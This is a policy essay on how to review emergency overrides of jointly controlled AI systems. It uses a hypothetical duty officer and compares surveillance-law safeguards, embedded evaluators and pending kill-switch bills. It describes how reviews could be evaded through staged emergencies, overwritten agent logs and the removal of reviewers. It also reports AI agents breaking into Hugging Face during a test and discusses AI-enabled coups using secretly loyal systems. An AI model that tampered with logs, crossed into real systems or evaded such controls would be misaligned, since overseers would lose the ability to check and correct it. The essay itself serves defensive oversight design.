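| Main test | Probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using the phone line or other facility | Whether the decision that the warrant was necessary and proportionate was lawful and reasonable | Whether evidence shows that the use is necessary and proportionate |
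| Information after a refusal | Officials may not use it in court or other official proceedings, and face further limits on information about Americans | The commissioner can order its destruction or restrict its use | The police must delete the data, results and outputs |

The EU deadline applies only to the police, though it looks the strictest. Article 5 sets no time limit for the authority to answer, so unless national law adds one, a slow authority could leave the cameras running. The British deadline applies to the reviewer. An override needs a deadline for each side, which is why Hallam has 24 hours and the reviewers have another 48.

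Such deadlines tend to grow. Congress extended FISA's deadline from 24 hours to 72 in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. During the coronavirus pandemic, the UK temporarily moved its deadline from the third working day to the ninth. Three working days can also span a full week, as they would for a commissioner deciding on a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter 2027. The parties should set the deadline in hours and let nobody extend it alone.

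Hallam restored the rule at 4.25, long before any of these deadlines would have expired, so reviewers could no longer stop the override. FISA addresses this problem by restricting the information whenever surveillance ends without an order, whether or not a judge refused one, so officials can't escape the restrictions by getting what they want in two days and then stopping. The parties should likewise review every override that has ended and, if they find misuse, take away whatever the company gained.

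In Hallam's case, the gain would be the model's analysis of the malicious program. The company would have to delete the analysis but could keep its copy of the program, which it had without the override. *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes the same distinction in the EU rule, which lets police keep input they acquired lawfully under another law. The auditor should take a sealed copy of the analysis before the company deletes it, because it may be the best evidence of misuse.

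There should also be an exception for danger to others. FISA lets officials use information about Americans after a refusal if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. If the model's analysis showed that the same intruders were about to attack a hospital, the company should be able to warn the hospital. The auditor should decide when the exception applies, since the company could otherwise keep whatever it liked by calling it urgent.

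### When the reviewers do not answer

If Wednesday's deadline passes without a decision, the action can either lapse or stand. If it lapses, the company has an incentive to send complete evidence quickly, but a reviewer can end the action by ignoring it, without giving a reason. If it stands, the company gains by sending evidence late, and a reviewer can approve a doubtful override without signing anything.

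Emergency FISA surveillance lapses after seven days without an order. The UK Act requires the commissioner to decide on an urgent warrant, which expires after the fifth working day anyway unless someone renews it.

The better default for an override depends on the action. Extra permissions, such as a lifted restriction, should lapse. But if Hallam had restored an older version of the model because intruders had altered the current one, an automatic lapse would bring the altered version back. Protective changes like this should stand until someone decides, and allowing only approved versions limits the harm. If nobody has decided about a suspended service after 24 hours, the company could start the restricted service for the hospital and the power grid, using an approved version.

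If the auditor misses the deadline for deciding whether Hallam behaved properly, the case should pass to a deputy whom the parties have named in advance, and the log should record who missed the deadline. The auditor's silence should never count as a decision, because treating it as approval would clear the company of misuse, and treating it as a finding against Hallam could cost the company its $50 million bond through the auditor's inattention.

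### Judge the action and the officer separately

Reviewers have to decide whether the action should continue and whether the people involved behaved properly. The answers can differ, as in these hypothetical cases.

| What the reviewers learn | The action | The people |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was real and Hallam followed the rule | Approve | No sanction |
| Both alarms were false, but she could not have known | Reverse whatever remains | No sanction |
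| She mistyped an account name and gave a stranger access | Reverse, and check what the stranger asked | Excuse her and improve the form |
| The attack was real, but she secretly added a paying customer's account | Reverse for that account | Punish her and the company |
| She had time to call the other parties but deliberately did not, and the older version she restored proves safer | Keep | Punish, though less severely |

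Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a warrant ends if the commissioner refuses to approve it, but whatever officials did under it beforehand remains lawful. This protects people who relied on the warrant in good faith. Copying the rule exactly for overrides would be a mistake, because it would also protect an officer who had invented the emergency.

Excusing honest mistakes encourages people to report them. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that oversees surveillance in Britain, records 333 errors reported by the intelligence agencies, up from 222 the year before. The largest increase came after MI5, the domestic security service, began checking more strictly the reasons its staff gave for searching large sets of personal data. Most of those errors were typing mistakes.

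MI5 also reported that it had failed to remove access to a hidden camera after the authorisation ended. It then searched for similar cases and found ten more. If MI5 had expected punishment for every one, it would have had less reason to look. IPCO saw no sign that any of the agencies' errors was an attempt to evade the safeguards. But the agencies reported most of these errors themselves, and someone who evades safeguards deliberately is unlikely to report it.

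### Why do reviewers refuse so few warrants?

According to IPCO, 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (about 9 per cent) and 565 of 3,028 hacking warrants (about 19 per cent) were urgent in 2024. Commissioners refused one interception warrant and eight hacking warrants, counting ordinary and urgent warrants together. Even if all nine refusals were of urgent warrants, commissioners would have refused only about 1 per cent of urgent warrants. In a form for 2023, IPCO asked public authorities to report separately how many urgent interception warrants commissioners later refused, so it could presumably publish that number.

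One explanation for the low number of refusals is that officials seldom ask for a warrant they should not have. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) takes this view, and credits careful applications and rigorous commissioners. The other is that commissioners miss most improper requests or are reluctant to refuse them. The number of refusals does not show which explanation is right. Nine refusals could mean that commissioners refused half of 18 improper warrants or a tenth of 90.

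Other figures give the favourable explanation some support, because they show that reviewers object more often than they refuse. Commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases in 2024 and then approved most of them. IPCO's staff, who decide on requests for communications data, rejected only 65 of about 320,500 requests but returned 29,129, or 9 per cent, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the request was necessary.

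This is less reassuring for urgent warrants and overrides, because the officer has already acted and can only improve her explanation, whereas an applicant who has not yet acted can still narrow the request. The parties should therefore record the reviewers' opinion before the company answers their questions, and publish how many staged misuses the reviewers recognise alongside how many overrides they condemn.

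Reviewers also need to check whether the matter was really urgent. Between 2019 and April 2024, the share of communications data requests that needed an answer within six working hours more than doubled, to 25 per cent. IPCO found that some authorities were misusing this category, which delayed routine requests. It raised the problem with them, and by November the share had fallen to 18 per cent. These authorities were only asking for faster consent, but officers who can act without consent are at least as tempted to claim urgency. The European Commission's *Recital 35* addresses this by requiring police to explain why they could not have asked earlier.

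### Hindsight and deference

By Monday, the reviewers know that the malicious program reached three servers and that the incident team stopped it. When Hallam acted, she knew about only two servers and didn't know how the night would end. People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a mistake called hindsight bias. Reviewers might judge the same decision at 3.10 as panic if the program had turned out to be harmless, but ask why Hallam waited 12 minutes if it had destroyed a hospital's files.

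The parties can reduce this bias by giving the reviewers the evidence in two stages. A clerk first shows them only what Hallam could have seen by 3.10, such as the alarm reports, and each reviewer signs an opinion on whether Hallam met the conditions. They then read the rest of the evidence and explain any change of mind. The tamper-evident log helps because it shows which evidence existed at 3.10. The method fails if the reviewers have already read about the attack in the newspapers. The first opinion can't be final, because evidence that the company staged the alarms will usually emerge later.

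Hindsight can also help a dishonest officer. If an override ends well, reviewers may not look closely at whether she had any right to use it.

Reviewers may also defer too much to Hallam. Those who have worked with her for years may not want to accuse her, and even strangers may feel that she knew best because she was there. Some deference is reasonable. British commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, under which a judge asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable instead of making it afresh. Reviewers of an override could treat condition 3, that no less intrusive step would have contained the attack, in the same way and ask whether a competent officer could have concluded the same. But they should decide for themselves whether the alarms sounded, whether Hallam made the calls and whose accounts she included.

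Reviewers may defer to each other too, so two of them should write their opinions separately before they talk. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising misuse, the chance that at least one does is 51 per cent. But if each independently condemns 10 per cent of honest uses, 19 per cent of honest uses will receive at least one adverse opinion. A single adverse opinion should therefore lead to a third review before any penalty.

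### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

IPCO's budget comes from the Home Secretary, who also issues many of the warrants that its commissioners review. For 2025/26 it received £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before. In October 2024, IPCO had already cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days to 80, which reduced their total time by 23 per cent, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO says the service for authorisations has not suffered, but warns that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. An office that fears cuts has a reason to avoid offending the minister who funds it, though nothing in IPCO's report suggests that the Home Secretary used the budget to influence a decision.

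When a judge refuses an emergency application under FISA, only the Attorney General, the same official who used the emergency power, checks whether the government obeys the limits on using the information.

Reviewers also depend on the organisations they review for evidence. After an inspection in November 2023, IPCO asked the Foreign Office for documents the ministry had cited in applications for overseas operations. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, saying they were outside IPCO's remit. The commissioner made a formal demand under his legal powers, and a new Foreign Secretary released the documents in September. That delay would be too long for an inquiry with a 30-day deadline. The reviewers of an override should therefore decide for themselves which documents are relevant, and treat the override as unjustified if the company withholds any of them.

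Suppose the company pays the auditor $2 million a year, and reporting misuse would raise her chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. Reporting it would cost her $400,000 on average, while overlooking it would probably cost her nothing. The company should therefore pay her fee into a fund it does not control and have no power to dismiss her over a finding.

The auditor has another conflict of interest in Hallam's case, because she slept through two phone calls. It would suit her to find that Hallam did not try hard enough to reach her. The agency also missed its calls, so it has the same conflict. A deputy who was not on call should use the phone company's records to decide whether Hallam met condition 2.

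### One reviewer for 200 overrides a month

If reviewing an override takes 45 minutes, reviewing 200 a month takes 150 hours, about one reviewer's full-time work. A busy hospital could produce that many overrides alone. A company like Hallam's has four a year, so it would take 600 such companies to produce as many.

One reviewer would fall behind if the number of overrides rose to 220 a month. Reading them all would take 165 hours, and 20 would go unread every month. After six months, 120 would be waiting, nearly all past their deadline. A second, independent reading of each override would add 150 hours a month, and ten fuller inquiries of 15 hours each would add another 150. With both, the office would need three reviewers, and probably a fourth to cover holidays and illness.

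British commissioners do not seem to have much more time for each case. They considered about 7,900 matters in 2024. At the new staffing level, they would have about an hour for each, even if they did nothing else.

A reviewer with 150 hours a month could read some overrides more thoroughly by skipping others. Suppose 30 of the 200 overrides show a warning sign, such as an unusually long duration, and 12 of the 200 are misuses, including 8 of the 30 with a warning sign. Suppose also that the reviewer recognises 30 per cent of misuses when spending 45 minutes on each override and 60 per cent when spending three hours.

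| How the reviewer spends 150 hours | Misuses recognised, on average |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes on each of the 200 | 3.6 |
| 3 hours on each of the 30 with a warning sign, and 45 minutes on 80 of the others chosen at random | 5.4 |
| The same, after the companies have learned to avoid the warning signs | 1.7 |

Sampling by risk works well until the companies learn what the reviewers look for. They can then make every misuse look ordinary, and the reviewers would do better to read everything.

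IPCO's inspectors used to read a large share of the paperwork on interception. Once commissioners had to approve warrants beforehand, IPCO decided in 2018 that inspectors no longer needed to read so much, and they used the time for deeper and broader inspections. They could read less because someone had already checked most warrants. Nobody has checked an override before its use, so reviewers should read every one and let the risk determine how long they spend on it.

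IPCO asks local councils, which use few surveillance powers, for a written assessment of their compliance before deciding whether to inspect in person or remotely. This approach would suit overrides poorly, because a dishonest company could reduce scrutiny by describing itself favourably. With only four overrides a year, Hallam's company should expect a full inquiry into each.

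## Choose reviewers for overrides of AI systems

A full inquiry into Ruth Hallam's override needs someone who can read the complete record within hours, examine server 31, question her in private, and penalize the company if she lied. The auditor and the agency can do this because the three parties agreed to it in advance. No major AI developer appears to share control of its models in this way. As of December 2026, several kinds of reviewer have some of these powers at real developers, but none of the main commitments, laws or bills requires anyone to review every use of an emergency override.

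### Staff and directors

The company's own safety staff see the most and can act fastest. They have accounts on the systems, know what normal overnight activity looks like, and could check Hallam's alarms within minutes. For companies that use highly advanced models internally, Stix and colleagues recommend formalizing this role with an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review.

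However, the company can dismiss its staff. In the November 2026 blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in an outside report on one of its incidents, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during a safety collaboration. thezvi leaves open whether OpenAI was right, but thinks the firings may discourage others from talking to outsiders.

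A board of directors can compel almost anything inside the company and can remove the chief executive. But it mostly sees what managers show it, and because many boards meet only a few times a year, it would need a committee on call. Help Net Security's opinion piece *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* advises boards to know who may stop each AI system and to document who accepted the remaining risk. Directors also have a duty to the company, which may have profited from the misuse, so they are better placed to carry out a sanction than to decide whether the company deserves one.

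### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A visiting auditor works largely from what the company hands over. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an example from early 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material is useful for judging an argument, but it would not reveal an extra customer account in Hallam's override.

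In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

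These terms are strong, but the evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information, or model architecture. The first two exclusions matter more for overrides. Without customer data, the evaluators might not discover that the company had lifted a restriction for a customer who paid, though the pseudonyms described earlier would largely solve this. A company could also try to protect its real reasons by discussing them only with its lawyers, so the parties to an override should require the company to keep the justification and its evidence outside legal privilege.

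Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will also pay it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

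OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a reviewer of overrides would have to do.

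The rules on talking to staff would also hinder such a reviewer. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on a pre-approved list contact Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also quotes an outside researcher saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

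Suppose an engineer told an assessor that managers had ordered the duty officer to invent an attack. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Reporting the refusal is better than silence, but the engineer would probably have to trust that OpenAI could not guess who had spoken. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and an agreement on overrides should include such interviews.

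### Governments and other states

A regulator can compel evidence that an evaluator can only request. According to Help Net Security, the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models largely with the developers' cooperation. Courts can also demand documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But even a quick lawsuit would take far longer than the 30 days allowed for the inquiry into Hallam's override.

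Some developers want a regulator with more power. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw models. Such an agency could make a company reverse an override if it learned of the override in time.

If several states share control of a system, the other states are the natural reviewers when one of them acts alone. Because they are in different time zones, somebody is usually at work. But the state that used the override may withhold intelligence, and no higher authority can easily force it to hand over evidence. The others can punish misuse mainly by refusing their key shares or leaving the agreement, and either could do more damage than the misuse. The states should therefore station a joint team of inspectors at the data centre before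 any dispute, with the right to copy records without the host's permission.

The table compares the candidates. The times are rough estimates, and assume that someone tells the reviewer about the override.

| Reviewer | What it can see | How soon it could start | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | Nearly everything | Minutes | Only what managers support |
| Board committee | Whatever it asks managers for | A day | Changes to staff, policy and management |
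| Visiting auditor | Documents and answers from the company | Weeks | Only what its contract provides |
| Embedded evaluator | Most relevant systems at Anthropic, agreed subjects at OpenAI | The same day | Little, but it can publish criticism |
| Government body | What the developer offers or the law lets it demand | Days to months | Evidence, changes or fines, if it has legal powers |
| Other states | What their agreement allows | Hours, with a staffed desk | Little beyond withdrawing cooperation |

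No single candidate is fast, independent and powerful. At Hallam's company, safety staff could halt an override, an embedded evaluator could lead the review, and the agency could demand any evidence the company withholds.

### Which promises and bills cover overrides?

| Commitment, law or bill | Latest position | Does it cover overrides? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR started in October 2026 | Partly. METR can report on incidents and practices, but the reported terms set no duty to review each override |
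| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Pilots announced in November 2026 | No. They study models and the tests and monitoring around them |
| White House accord | Companies signed in September 2026 | Not individual uses, though an auditor could examine the override as an internal control |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Not as they happen. An audit might come a year later |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Only shutdowns that the government orders |
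| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate blocked a fast-track attempt in September 2026 | It would require a switch but leave its use to the company |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in September 2026 | No. It concerns standards for controlling AI agents |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation but not a fine. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reports that it also covers internal controls and a board committee.

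The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to an accountable override, although the government would be the one using it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would apply to developers with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to suspend or shut down a system. The procedure would then be:

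1. The company carries out the order, preserves the model weights and operating data, and notifies users where practicable.
2. The Secretary verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review, and reports to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order.
3. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
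4. The company may also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The audit checks only whether the company obeyed. The Secretary reviews whether giving the order was right, and a court then does so if the company sues.

The bill would rarely require the company to report an override like Hallam's. It would set a 15-day deadline for reporting covered incidents, which include an AI system changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation. A duty officer who lifts a restriction under a pretext is a person misusing an authorised power, so her act alone would not count.

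Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a shutdown switch. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to a fast-track vote because a broad rule might cover ordinary software, such as tools for checking prescriptions. A separate proposal, described by DW, would send the most powerful models to independent security auditors accredited through the Commerce Department. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, it could be months before any shutdown bill became law. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported at the end of September that senators might not introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse.

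### How much a review can prove

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the best current practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

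The levels describe audits of companies, but we can apply them loosely to an override. A reviewer who reads Hallam's record and sends the company questions offers about as much assurance as AAL-1. She can find missing evidence or a broken time limit. If she also receives the server logs directly and chooses whom to interview, she is closer to AAL-2 and has a good chance of noticing a hidden account. METR's access at Anthropic is a step toward this kind of review. OpenAI's pilots examine a few subjects in depth but lack the view of the whole company that AAL-2 requires. Reviews by the company's own staff or board have no level, because the scale is for independent auditors.

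Only AAL-4 would rule out a deception like a staged emergency, so no reviewer today can guarantee that an emergency was real. Reviewers of one override have an easier job than auditors of a whole company, because they can spend a month examining a few servers and 75 minutes of activity. They may well catch a clumsy fake, and the staged tests described earlier are the best way to estimate how often they would.

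Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major events, such as serious incidents, rather than at the next periodic audit. Adding overrides to the list of events would be a small change to an embedded evaluator's contract and would close the largest gap in the current commitments.

### One log entry, thousands of actions

Suppose Hallam's incident team had used 20 AI agents to analyse the malicious program, and each agent took an action every five seconds. If the auditor woke at 3.40, half an hour after the override began, the agents would have taken 7,200 actions. By 4.25 they would have taken 18,000. Reading them all at 15 seconds each would take 75 hours, but the reviewers have only 72 hours from the start of the override to make their first decision.

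Real incidents are already larger than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found cases where its models had crossed into real systems. A review that large is possible, but it can come long after the harm.

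Software has to review the override first. It can determine whether every account was on Hallam's list, whether every server was within the permitted scope, and whether any agent continued after the rule came back into force. It can run these checks while the agents work and stop the agents at the first violation. However, in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals reported by ITPro, 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

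Deciding whether an action served the defence is harder. Suppose 10 of the 18,000 actions improperly helped a paying customer, and an AI model screens them all, flagging 90 per cent of improper actions and 1 per cent of proper ones. On average, reviewers would receive 9 improper actions and about 180 false alarms. Reading all 189 at five minutes each would take a manageable 16 hours or so. The model would miss one improper action on average, and a random check of 200 unflagged actions would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

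The company could also split the customer's job into many small steps that each look like ordinary defensive work. Screening the steps one at a time might then miss all of them. The software should group actions by task and show where the results went, so that a reviewer can see that a set of harmless-looking requests produced a report for someone outside the incident team.

The screening model also needs checking. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. People may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A companion report lists auditability, traceable identity and interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents, but finds that methods for systems of many agents are still being researched.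 Because the Consensus is not a policy document, it does not give reviewers a right of access to any information.

The auditor should choose the screening model, preferably from another developer, and test it by mixing staged misuse into the actions it checks. The model should not be able to close a case, because intruders could plant text that misleads it, and the agents' actions alone don't show whether the company staged the attack.

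## Keep the log and the reviewers out of the override's reach

Even with a well-tested screening model, an auditor can't punish anyone if the company dismisses her before the results arrive. The deterrence calculation so far has assumed that misusing the override doesn't change the review. An override is self-protecting if using it makes punishment for that use less likely.

### How far the chance of punishment can fall

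In the original example, the company gains 100 from a misuse and faces an expected penalty of 150. If the act itself cuts the chance of a sanction by a fraction *d*, misuse is unattractive only when

(1 − *d*) × *v* × *k* × *c* × *S* > *G*.

With these numbers, the expected penalty deters only if 150 × (1 − *d*) exceeds 100, so *d* has to stay below one third. For example, the expected penalty is 120 when *d* is 0.2, but it falls to 90, which is too low, when *d* is 0.4.

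Doubling the sanction raises the limit on *d* to two thirds, and multiplying it by ten raises the limit to about 93 per cent, but no sanction is large enough if *d* is 1. A second independent reviewer also helps, because it raises the chance of recognition from 30 to 51 per cent and the expected penalty to 255. If the company gets rid of one of the two reviewers, it still faces an expected penalty of 150.

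The limit is tighter for a company whose earlier misuse is still under review. Suppose it expects to lose another 150 over that misuse. Weakening the review then also saves it *d* × 150 on the old case. The new misuse is unattractive only if 150 × (1 − *d*) − 150 × *d* exceeds 100, so *d* must be below one sixth.

Nobody can measure *d* directly, but the parties can look for ways an override might raise it. One way is by accidentally giving the company control of the logging system. For example, if the auditor's alerts travel through the same servers as the public service, suspending the service also stops the alerts.

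The company can also leave the log intact but remove the reviewers, or cut their budget until they can't do the work. This rarely requires an override, because ordinary powers already let a company cancel a contract and a government dismiss an official.

Finally, an act can succeed so completely that nobody is left to enforce a sanction. Reviewers may then know exactly what happened, but *c*, the chance that a sanction follows, is zero.

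### Logs in ordinary files

Some AI agents can rewrite the logs of their own actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which people run on their own computers to handle files, email and web services. Most of these agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. An operating system such as Linux can limit ordinary programs to adding entries to a log. Many of these agents have no comparable protection because the AI model, its tools and its access to files all operate at the same level of trust.

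Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents, mostly in their recommended settings, and tried each attack up to three times. In three of the four, an attacker who could only send the agent messages tampered with its log. These included NemoClaw, the only agent they rated as protecting its logs even partially. They could test a security audit function in two of the agents, and a malicious add-on evaded it in both.

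The study does not cover hosted coding assistants, which run under tighter control, or the internal systems of large AI companies. But if Ruth Hallam's incident team had used agents like those it does cover to analyse the malicious program, an intruder who could get a message to one of them might have been able to change the record of what it did. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the software running the agent should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only or tamper-evident. For an override, the software should also send each entry to another machine as soon as it writes it.

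### The dismissals of January 2025

Two US cases show how slowly courts may respond when a government removes its own reviewers. Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal departments. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them, including those at all but two cabinet agencies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting lawsuit.

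The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a specific reason. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress adopted that rule in 2022, after Trump dismissed two inspectors in 2020. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She wrote that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable harm and that the president could lawfully dismiss them again after giving notice. By then he had nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies.

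Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dismissal. In July 2026, a year and a half after the inspectors were dismissed, she set dates for the two sides to prepare their requests for a ruling without a trial. The inspectors had won no relief by then.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism measures. On 21 January 2025, the White House asked two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days and dismissed them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). In May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful. He wrote that an unlimited power of removal would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight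 board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July, the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

The Supreme Court changed the law on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, it held six to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of such executive agencies, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices, such as certain courts and the Federal Reserve, carry no executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

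The board's former members are still challenging their removal. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that their lawyer told the appeals court Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its founding law. The court has suspended Walton's order, so the members will stay out of office unless it rules for them. Even a victory would come too late to return one of them to his seat. Under the order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), he could have served until 29 January 2026 at the latest, more than nine months before that hearing.

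A body can also formally exist after its reviewers have gone. In July 2026, the White House cited *Slaughter* when it dismissed two members of the Election Assistance Commission, which advises states on running elections. A third member resigned, and a fourth had left in April, so the commission has nobody to lead it, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*.

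None of these dismissals followed an emergency override, and the lawsuits do not depend on whether the president wanted to stop a particular inquiry. But the agency that reviews Hallam's override might belong to the US executive branch. If so, a president who ordered an override could probably dismiss the head of the agency reviewing it, and a court might take years to decide whether the dismissal was legal.

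Congress may still be able to protect lower-ranking officials. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* describes a ruling that retroactively reinstated a federal prosecutor, with back pay, under a 1978 law that protects civil servants. A higher court could disagree, but if the ruling stands, the agency should have a career official sign the findings instead of a presidential appointee.

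### When nobody can enforce a sanction

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who might refuse. The paper describes three ways around this obstacle:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
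- The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties that security tests miss.
- A few officials could keep the most capable systems for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves.

Joint control of an AI system is a similar obstacle, because the auditor and the agency can refuse to take part. An override removes that obstacle while in effect.

Penalties work badly against people who might end up above the law. Suppose a plot has a 10 per cent chance of success, success is worth 10,000 to the plotters, and failure always brings the full penalty of 1,000. Their average gain from success is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 and their average penalty is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so they come out 100 ahead on average, even though reviewers would recognise every failed attempt.

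In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that an attempted coup might put AI systems in power instead of the plotters. To seize power, the plotters would have to trust the systems, and they could not easily use people to keep them under control. If AI systems took power in half of all successful plots, the plotters' average gain in the example would fall to 500, and the sanction would deter them if they believed the estimate. But everyone else would face a worse danger, so the objection hardly weakens the case for precautions.

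There are more basic doubts about the argument's premises. It requires AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials across much of a government, and rivals to the plotters who lack comparable systems. Hallam's override gave three named accounts four hours to analyse one program, which is far less power than the argument assumes. The argument applies mainly to actions that would give one party lasting, exclusive use of a very capable model without its restrictions.

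### Actions that no override can reach

The simplest remedy is a list of actions that the override can never perform, however serious the emergency. It should include:

- changing or deleting log entries, or stopping the copies held outside the company;
- replacing a trustee, witness or reviewer, or blocking their access;
- creating accounts or keys that will still work after the override ends;
- lifting the model's restrictions on attacking the log or the reviewers' computers;
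- changing the list.

The trustees' programs can reject any request for one of these actions without judging the reason given. Indirect routes are harder to find. The parties should trace everything the review depends on, such as electricity, network connections, staff accounts, door passes and money, and check whether the officer could cut any of it off with her override powers.

If intruders broke into the company's own log server, Hallam would need to disconnect it. She can do so safely if the auditor and the agency already hold full copies and the log can continue from one of them.

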